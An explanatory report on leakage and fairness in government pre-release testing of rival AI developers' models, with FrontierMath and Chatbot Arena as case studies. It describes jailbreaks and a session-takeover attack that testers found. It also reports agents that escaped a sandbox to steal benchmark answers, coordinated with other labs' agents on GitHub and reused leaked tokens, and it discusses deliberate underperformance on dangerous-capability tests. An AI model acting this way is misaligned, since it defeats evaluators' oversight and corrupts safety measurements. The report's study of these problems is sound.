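# Fairness and leakage when governments test rival AI developers' models before release

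## What government testers do, what can leak and what fair treatment means

Several governments now run bodies, called state evaluators, that test new AI models. Many of these are pre-deployment tests, which take place before the developer releases the model. The testers look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks. They also test safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and other measures that stop a model from giving harmful help.

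The British government's evaluator, AISI, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

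The companies being tested are rivals. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell to many of the same customers, so information that a state evaluator shares with only one of them may be worth money. The public also has a stake, because it depends on the verdict but sees little of the test. After Britain and the United States jointly examined an OpenAI model in 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* provided a high-level overview and a snapshot of the findings, with a longer technical report for readers who wanted it.

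### One test from start to finish

According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute writes its tasks, plans its analysis and drafts its report before it has access to a model. The draft includes the sort of headline statement the institute expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers also review all this beforehand, because there may be very little time once access opens.

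The developer then grants access, largely on its own terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers can often only send prompts and read replies, and rarely get even this access more than a few weeks before launch. This is called black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access, which gives full access to them. The paper notes that AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

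AISI also asks for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

The tester then runs its test items, each of which is a single question, task or simulated environment. Some items are written questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Others are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tested model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Human experts may also spend days writing prompts to try to get past the model's safeguards. AISI plans to start with automated tests that take a few days and to move to slower manual work, lasting up to several weeks, only where the early results look worrying.

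Testers spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to draw out a model's full ability. Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

Results go back to the developer before launch. The developer then decides whether to release the model, delay it or change it.

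### How knowledge of a test gets out

Leakage is any flow of information about a test that lets a developer change the score without changing the property the test is meant to measure. To prevent it, testers use a held-out set, which consists of items they keep from developers so that nobody can train on them. Contamination occurs when such items or their answers end up in a model's training data. Information leaks through four main channels.

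Test items can leak most directly through the developer's own logs. An unreleased model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the company receives every item the tester sends as a prompt and could store it. AISI's remedy is a non-logging guarantee, a promise by the developer not to record what the tester sends, but the tester has no easy way to check that the developer has kept it. Open-weight models, whose parameters are public, avoid the problem because the tester can run them on its own machines. For closed models, testers could use a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which software it is running, though Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must become more efficient before they can be relied on at scale. A developer can also know the items because it supplied them. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against hacking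 requests, it used queries from OpenAI, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The testers still found a single attack that worked on every query.

Score feedback covers whatever results the tester reports to the developer, from a single total to item-by-item marks. Item marks show the developer what to improve. A single total is mostly harmless, but repeated totals allow adaptive overfitting, which means tuning to a hidden test through its scores without seeing any items. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model to a hidden test of 200 items, and each version has a true ability of 60%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 65% on average, and the developer can announce that score.

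Written findings and advice convey much more information, as they are meant to. When the US institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST, its parent agency, said it planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows what such feedback can contain. Government testers found that they could get a request past Anthropic's filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and the company fixed the vulnerability. They also built a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the filters missed it. Anthropic says it restructured the safeguard to address that whole class of attack.

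If a tester's advice leads the developer to make a general repair, it improves the safeguard, which is what the test measures, so nothing has leaked under the definition above. If the developer instead blocks one known attack and leaves similar ones open, the result of a repeated test will improve more than the safeguard does. A tester who repeats only the old attacks cannot tell which kind of repair the developer made.

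Finally, evaluators can leak what they remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently pass tacit knowledge about one company's systems to another. AISI limits this risk by restricting information to named groups, who see only what their role requires, and by using code names for each company and test. Controls elsewhere seem looser. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found no standard procedure for withdrawing evaluators' access, so people who no longer need it may keep it indefinitely.

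Since the summer of 2026, testers have had to count the models themselves as part of this channel. UK AISI was comparing seven models over 122 runs on two simulated networks, with open internet access so that the agents (models working on their own through many steps) could fetch tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used this material. OpenAI (2026) adds that its GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. So one company's model was working with material left by another's, in a test meant to measure each separately. Neither account reports that this raised a score.

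An internal OpenAI test, with no government involvement, went further that July. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, inferred that the hosting company Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the benchmark they were attempting, and took solutions from its production database. According to the Hugging Face report quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the intruders accessed no customer assets other than solution sets. The models obtained the answers during the test rather than in training, so this was not contamination in the strict sense. But an owner can no longer keep a held-out set safe merely by not sharing it.

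### Why a leak can push a score either way

When a test ranks models by ability, a developer wants a high score, and leaked items can help it get one. A test of dangerous ability can reverse this incentive, because a developer that wants to launch on schedule may prefer its model to look weak at hacking or biology and its safeguards to look strong. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged flaw in its cyber safeguards. A developer with leaked items could train a model to fail or refuse only those items, which is called narrow suppression. AISI lists deliberate failure on specific tasks as a future concern but does not say that it has caught anyone doing this.

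For example, a model might answer 60% of 200 items correctly, and 40 items of average difficulty might leak. The developer could then train the model on the answers to those 40 items, or train it to refuse only those items.

| | 40 leaked items | 160 other items | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 24 correct | 96 correct | 60% |
| After training on the answers | 40 correct | 96 correct | 68% |
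| After training to refuse the leaked items | 0 correct | 96 correct | 48% |

The model's score on the other 160 items stays at 60%. If a government had set 50% as its level of concern, the leak would have brought the overall score below that level without making the model less dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model fulfils 60% of harmful requests and then learns to refuse the 40 known ones, the measured rate again falls to 48%, but attackers using any other request succeed as often as before.

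More generally, if *p* is the true score and *f* the leaked share of the items, training on the answers raises the score to *p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and refusing the leaked items lowers it to *p*(1 − *f*). The gap between the two scores is always *f*, here 20 points. For a model that already answers 90% of the items correctly, the same leak can add only 2 points but can remove 18. Suppression therefore becomes the larger distortion as models get better at dangerous tasks.

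Testers who know which items leaked can score only the rest. Usually they don't know, so they can mistake a score of 68% for progress or 48% for safety.

It isn't always clear whether a developer wants its model to score high or low on hacking tests. Hacking skill is also a selling point, because defenders want it, and OpenAI has cited AISI's results as evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

### Four meanings of fair treatment

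Rival developers who ask for fair treatment may be asking for different things.

Equal entry concerns which developers can have their models tested, and on what terms. AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, which is a sensible use of scarce staff. But this gives the largest companies the benefit of expert attacks on their safeguards and the prestige of government testing, while smaller firms may get neither.

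Equal test conditions mean that every model gets the same test items, time and tools, and the same effort to elicit its capabilities. But a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so treating every model identically can understate what some can do. If testers tailor their approach to each model, the scores depend partly on how much effort they put in. UK AISI describes how much tailored effort each model should get as an open question that affects any comparison between systems.

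Developers are another source of inequality because they decide who receives access and in what form (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). If one company provides a helpful-only model for a month and another allows only black-box prompts for a week, a lower score for the second may reflect only the tester's more limited access. Access can also differ between testers. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before the launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times story cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI therefore missed the period when safeguards could still be changed before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out. The choice may not have been Anthropic's alone.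 In October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release and had since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Equal information means that each developer learns as much about the test as its rivals do, both before and after it. During 2025, OpenAI's staff met AISI's roughly once a week, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers in critical phases. A rival without such contacts learns less about how the government's evaluators think, even if no developer sees any test items. A tester can meet this standard by telling every developer the same amount, whether that is a great deal or nothing.

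Equal use and publication means that the same result has the same consequences for every company. A state evaluator treats two companies unequally if it publishes one's failure but shares the other's only in private, even when it tested both the same way.

### Secrecy against disclosure

The argument for keeping tests secret is that a leaked test is hard to replace. Experts need a long time to write good test items, a leak may never be discovered, and a falsely reassuring score is worse than no score because a government will act on it. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) cites the risk of manipulation as the reason for keeping details of the institute's methods confidential, and the United States has turned to a classified benchmark.

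The case for disclosure is that developers can fix the faults they are told about. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, an intruder could take over the session about half the time. CAISI reported the attack at once and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, which it could not have done if it had received only a score. In longer work on biological safeguards, AISI repeatedly tested OpenAI's defences as OpenAI strengthened them, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company has good reason to present the partnership well, but the fixes it lists are specific.

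Testers also make mistakes, and a developer can contest a mistake only if it can see it. In some of AISI's 122 runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. AISI discovered this while investigating the incident on GitHub. A developer that received only a total score could not have spotted the problem, and its score might have partly reflected AISI's error.

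AISI wants to share enough for developers to trust its results and act on them, but "without revealing our full testing methodology". It says it still needs to work out with the companies how much to share.

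## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: when some developers saw more than others

FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, two privately run tests on which developers wanted high scores, show what happens when rival developers have unequal access. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Chatbot Arena is a website, opened in 2023, where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

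### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch kept the problems confidential so that no model could be trained on them. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss problems by email. The poster believed that most of them expected Epoch not to share the questions and answers.

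OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model, on 20 December. A new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI that day but did not mention the company's access to the problems. Epoch confirmed that access in January 2025, after the forum post. Epoch had been free to tell all its contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but it told only some of them.

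Epoch later withheld more. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the following division as of the GPT-5.4 test.

| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could read | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 48 | 28 | 28 |

No other developer had any of this. The 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3 offer weaker protection than the 20 unseen problems in Tier 4, because a company that can read a problem can pay someone to solve it.

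At the December presentation, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models scored below 2% and that o3 could exceed 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing time per problem. Epoch could not verify the o3 figure because its held-out set did not exist yet. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%, on 18 April 2025.

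Other factors could explain that gap without leaked answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing time or a stronger scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI also tested on 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Candid.Technology reports that the December score probably came from a version of the model with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI led with its highest score, but its December results also included a lower one that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana.

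Epoch apologised for the secrecy but defended the score. It said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the result was legitimate. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, passed on a statement from an OpenAI employee that the company had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide the development of o3. One of the contributing mathematicians was not much reassured, and pointed out that even a written promise would be hard to check.

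The held-out problems allow a partial check, because a model trained on leaked solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions it wasn't trained on. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the shared ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out. These results are decent evidence against large-scale training on the answers but poor evidence against a small effect, because with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance alone can produce a gap of 15 percentage points.

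A company that holds the problems could also benefit from them without training on them. Commenters on the LessWrong post argued that it can score dozens of small experimental models on the problems and keep the design changes that help, while a rival gets one score for each finished model. OpenAI denied doing this for o3, and outsiders cannot check.

Test conditions also differed for more mundane reasons. Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's computers for data security, but had so many technical failures that it scored the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems. When Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, network errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch generally marked those problems wrong instead of retrying them, because the evaluation was urgent, but it gave Google's Gemini models at least ten retries.

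Secrecy also had a drawback. In June 2026 Epoch issued a second version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and deleting 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Developers had been competing for a year and a half on a test with many faulty problems, and only OpenAI was in a position to look at the reference solutions.

Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%. Unless OpenAI's access had widened, leaked solutions cannot account for a score that high, because at least 13 of the 41 private problems left in Tier 4 were ones it had never seen. A model that failed all of those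 could have scored at most 68%.

Epoch AI has since changed its terms. It sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems, and it promises in *FrontierMath* to grant that access uniformly and give no company exclusive rights.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, some developers made more attempts and collected more data than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena converts votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct contests, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

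Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 anonymous models from Meta on Chatbot Arena, in the weeks before Meta launched Llama 4. Google had 10, and no academic laboratory had any. The Arena published scores only for models that developers later released. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified each model by asking it who had made it.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes that this was favouritism. The operators say that they had published their policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. They add that in 2025 they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere competes on the Arena and employs many of the paper's authors, who declare this interest and say that Cohere had tested nothing privately before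 it ran the study's experiments.

LMArena seems to be right that the rule was open to all developers. But they have equal access only if they all know about the rule and have several variants to submit. A small laboratory with one finished model gains nothing from being allowed to submit 27.

Developers' access to Arena data was just as uneven. A developer that runs its own model sees every question Arena users send to it, so appearing in more contests gives the developer more free examples of what the test contains. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. It also objects that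 the share of open models is 40.9%, not under 9% as the paper reports. The figures differ largely because the paper's 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

To measure the value of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data used in the final stage of training. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. An AI judge compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

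| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is not the Arena, since it has no human voters and its questions never change. This is a fair reason to question the size of the effect, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings. The Arena's questions also repeat, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

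Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the Arena is meant to measure. Training on voters' questions makes a model better at pleasing those voters, so if the Arena measures that, the higher score reflects a real improvement. But companies advertise their rankings as a measure of general quality, and by that standard the training raised the score while leaving quality about the same.

### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

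A developer that tests ten equally good versions and reports only the highest score gains about 1.5σ by luck, where σ is the standard error, the typical random error in one score. Most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts, and the gain rises to only about 2σ with 27 versions and 2.2σ with 50.

To test this on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly says the difference is within the expected statistical noise, but a developer with many entries can exploit that noise. The margins of error in the experiment imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would have scored about 22 points too high.

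The two sides mainly disagree about how much this matters in practice. The paper's simulation suggests gains of 50 to 100 points, but it is a weak basis for any figure. The paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, and LMArena notes that the simulation's spread between variants is arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents σ is roughly 6 points, which puts the best of 50 about 14 points too high. Luck alone therefore probably inflates a score by 10 to 25 points, enough to pass several close rivals but not enough to make a mediocre model look excellent.

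New votes gradually correct the error, because they are unaffected by the earlier luck. A model chosen on 2,000 votes and then given 2,000 more keeps half of its undeserved lead. LMArena has promised to mark scores as provisional until those 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than 10 variants at once.

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score isn't only a matter of luck. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena considers it good to help developers find their best model, and for users it probably is. But a rival with a single entry didn't get that help, and the ranking doesn't show which developers did.

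### What repeated scores give away

Adaptive overfitting can do much more damage when the developer also uses each score to design the next attempt.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how contestants could raise their score on a hidden test without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and a contestant submits 100 sheets of random answers, which score around 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The contestant then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that those sheets, like the ones that scored above 50%, agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. A final sheet made by majority vote among all 100 will score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best random sheet. On new items the method still scores 50%.

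In general, the error from picking the best of *k* submissions on a test of *n* items grows slowly with *k*, like √(log *k* / *n*). The error from the voting trick grows like √(*k* / *n*), so a tester needs a test twice as long to allow twice as many submissions at the same risk. With 400 submissions the false score reaches 69%, while with 100 submissions and 10,000 items it is only 53%.

Ordinary tuning can go wrong in a similar way, even though no AI company submits random answers. A developer keeps the changes that raised the score, including those that raised it by luck.

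Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, announces a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In the example, with a first score of 50% and a margin of 5 points, hardly any random sheet would reach 55%, so the contestant would see "50%" repeatedly and learn almost nothing. The error in the announced best score then grows only with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, even if the contestant adapts to every reply. However, an honest developer who improves by 3 points doesn't find out. A cap on resubmission, such as NIST uses in its face recognition tests, is cruder but easier to explain.

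*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a method for cases where the developer has practice items of the same kind as the hidden test items. The tester compares the developer's scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the tester returns the practice score, which tells the developer nothing new about the hidden items. If they disagree, the developer has overfitted to the practice items, and the tester returns the hidden score with random noise added. Each disagreement counts toward a fixed limit, and the tester retires the hidden set when the limit is reached. A state evaluator could adopt this method without revealing any test items, if it had the resources to write a second set for practice.

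There is good reason to think this danger is smaller in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on public leaderboards with scores on final hidden data in more than a hundred competitions on the site Kaggle, and found little sign of substantial adaptive overfitting. But the contestants were mostly trying to build good models, and many of the tests were large, whereas tests of dangerous abilities may have only a few dozen items.

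### How much contamination changes a score

Developers can also contaminate their models by accident, because benchmark questions circulate on the web. In 2024 Xu and colleagues checked 31 models by measuring how well each could predict the exact wording of well-known mathematics benchmarks. They found strong evidence of leakage in about half, according to the summary in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The models are old and the benchmarks were public, so the figure is weak evidence about hidden government tests. But Trask and colleagues think a non-logging guarantee could fail through carelessness alone, which is their reason for testing inside secure enclaves.

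Xu and colleagues had to infer the leakage afterwards, whereas Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) caused it deliberately in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum.

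The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems, or changed only the numbers, success fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they report for this check. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40.

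These models are tiny, and for the biggest of them, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of all the training text, far more than an accidental leak would put into a commercial model. Training for longer on fresh text also reduced the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold may be lower than 100 for a model thousands of times the size. Testers can already use the same check, rewriting some items to see whether the score holds.

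### When the developer wants a low score

A developer may prefer a low score on a government test of dangerous abilities, so selecting among versions would bias the result downward instead of upward. If 27 equally capable versions each have a true score of 60% on a 200-item hacking test, the lowest will score about 53% by chance. State evaluators get so little time with a model that a developer has little chance to try many versions and keep the lowest official score. But it can still run similar tests itself and submit whichever version looks weakest. Evaluators can protect against this by making sure that the version they tested is the one the public gets. Chatbot Arena did not guarantee this, and the o3 that OpenAI released differed from the one it had announced.

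Rewording can also show that a model has learned to suppress a single leaked item, because the model refuses the original request but answers a paraphrase of it. Comparing scores on shared and held-out items can show this too, since narrow suppression would lower the score on the items the developer knew instead of raising it. UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own queries, and a second set that the company had never seen would have allowed that comparison.

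Government testers would find it harder to copy LMArena's own remedy, which is to wait for another 2,000 votes. Those votes cost LMArena little, but new tasks on biological weapons are more expensive and take longer to get.

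## The UK AI Security Institute: confidential methods and feedback to developers

Since its first months, AISI has tried to keep its tests secret while still giving developers useful advice. It has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests, and in its February 2024 policy it called itself a secondary check on developers, not a regulator. It could not test every released model, so it chose those that seemed most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on how much computing power the developer had used for training and how widely available the model would be.

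The institute planned to publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It did not aim to call any system "safe", gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", and took no responsibility for their decisions to release models. Because the institute does not certify models, a developer has less to gain from training a model specifically to do well on the tests. But if the feedback is wrong, the developer has no warranty to rely on and cannot inspect the confidential methods to find the error.

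Some of the tests are small enough for a minor leak to matter. The policy document includes results on 101 microbiology questions, where models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If ten of those questions leaked, a model that answers 60% correctly could gain about 4 percentage points by learning the answers, or lose about 6 by refusing to answer.

By October 2024, UK AISI was asking developers to promise not to log its prompts. It also wanted regular technical discussions, before and during each test, with the staff who knew the model best, and the results of the developer's own tests so that it could calibrate its own. It is hard to hold such discussions without revealing AISI's methods, because an engineer who hears which results AISI wants to compare can guess what it is measuring. The institute had not settled how much to tell developers in general, or how to report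 findings that touch on national security, where it might be unable to explain a fault to the company that has to fix it.

AISI has since become more open about its tools. It has released Inspect, the software that runs its tests, along with dozens of evaluations for other researchers to use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute checks whether a model would sabotage safety research while working as an assistant inside an AI company. AISI now seems to be more secretive about individual test items than about its methods in general.

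### How the institute protects its tests

AISI compares its advance planning to preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Its plan covers the tasks, a draft report, the ways a capability could lead to harm, the human or model scores used for comparison, and the scoring rules. This helps fairness between rivals because staff cannot see a company's score and then pick an analysis that flatters it. But staff choose the final prompts and settings after they get access, so they may put more effort into some models than others. A company that suspected unfair treatment would need to see both the plan and the report, and AISI mentions only its own research directors and outside advisers as reviewers.

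AISI's separate tasks for tuning and scoring could also limit leaks. Staff could discuss the tuning tasks with the developer's engineers, who often know best how to get their model to perform well, without revealing the scoring tasks.

Because AISI uses code names, an outsider who sees a message about a test can't tell whose model is coming. News of a launch is valuable to competitors even without details of the test. Inside the institute, the restricted groups limit how much any one person could leak, and security specialists regularly try to break into the systems to find weak points.

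These measures protect against careless staff and outside intruders, but much less against the developer, whose own computers receive the test items. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the developer will release. This would give testers more time, but it would also put the items on the developer's servers while the company could still train the final model on them. AISI has not settled how similar a proxy must be for its results to apply to the final model.

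### From joint tests to published scores

In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. They jointly evaluated two models before release that year, and AISI published its accounts of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. A joint test lets two teams check each other's work, but it also exposes the test items and the unreleased model to more people. The two governments still test together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

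By 2026 AISI was publishing detailed scores for named models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

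AISI also published how many attempts each model got and its budget in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

| Models | Attempts up to 10 million tokens | Attempts up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

A rival can use these figures to check whether a comparison is fair. AISI tested the three newest models under the same conditions but never gave the two oldest the larger budget. Even an equal budget can favour one company, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and a model that works in longer steps reaches it sooner. In the summer, AISI reported that raising such limits changes both models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

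The small number of attempts also makes the success rates uncertain. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally able and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview is the stronger model.

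AISI published a similar assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, calling it one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks and the second to complete one of its multi-step simulations. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. AISI said both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. AISI therefore publicly described the dangerous abilities of both companies' models, which comes close to equal publication. However, the post on Mythos Preview does not cover the terms of access or any private advice to Anthropic, so a competitor can't tell whether the two companies learned the same amount.

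AISI has also published a detailed description of its simulation "The Last Ones", and a developer could use the description to build similar exercises for training. This may do little harm to future testing, since AISI says that simulations without active defenders will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it plans harder ones with defenders.

### Why a fix uses up the test that found it

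A published hacking score gives a developer only a rough idea of what to change. Feedback on safeguards is more specific because it is meant to help the developer fix them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the aims of this work as informing governments about AI's risks and helping leading developers strengthen their systems. To help developers, AISI has to disclose to them the findings it relies on to inform governments.

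In 2025 the companies also gave AISI extensive information and access. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also let testers switch off individual defences to examine the rest separately. Anthropic gave British and American testers several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to detect attempts to get around a model's restrictions. It also provided design documents, a record of known weaknesses and live access to the filters' scores, so that testers could see how close each attempt came to succeeding.

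In return, AISI sent OpenAI detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. OpenAI improved its monitoring system against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, and measured the improvement against the same set.

A tester who wants a flaw fixed has to give the developer the attack that revealed it. This is a sensible way to repair a system, but afterwards the attack can no longer show how well the system resists attacks in general. A held-out question, by contrast, stays useful as long as the tester keeps it secret.

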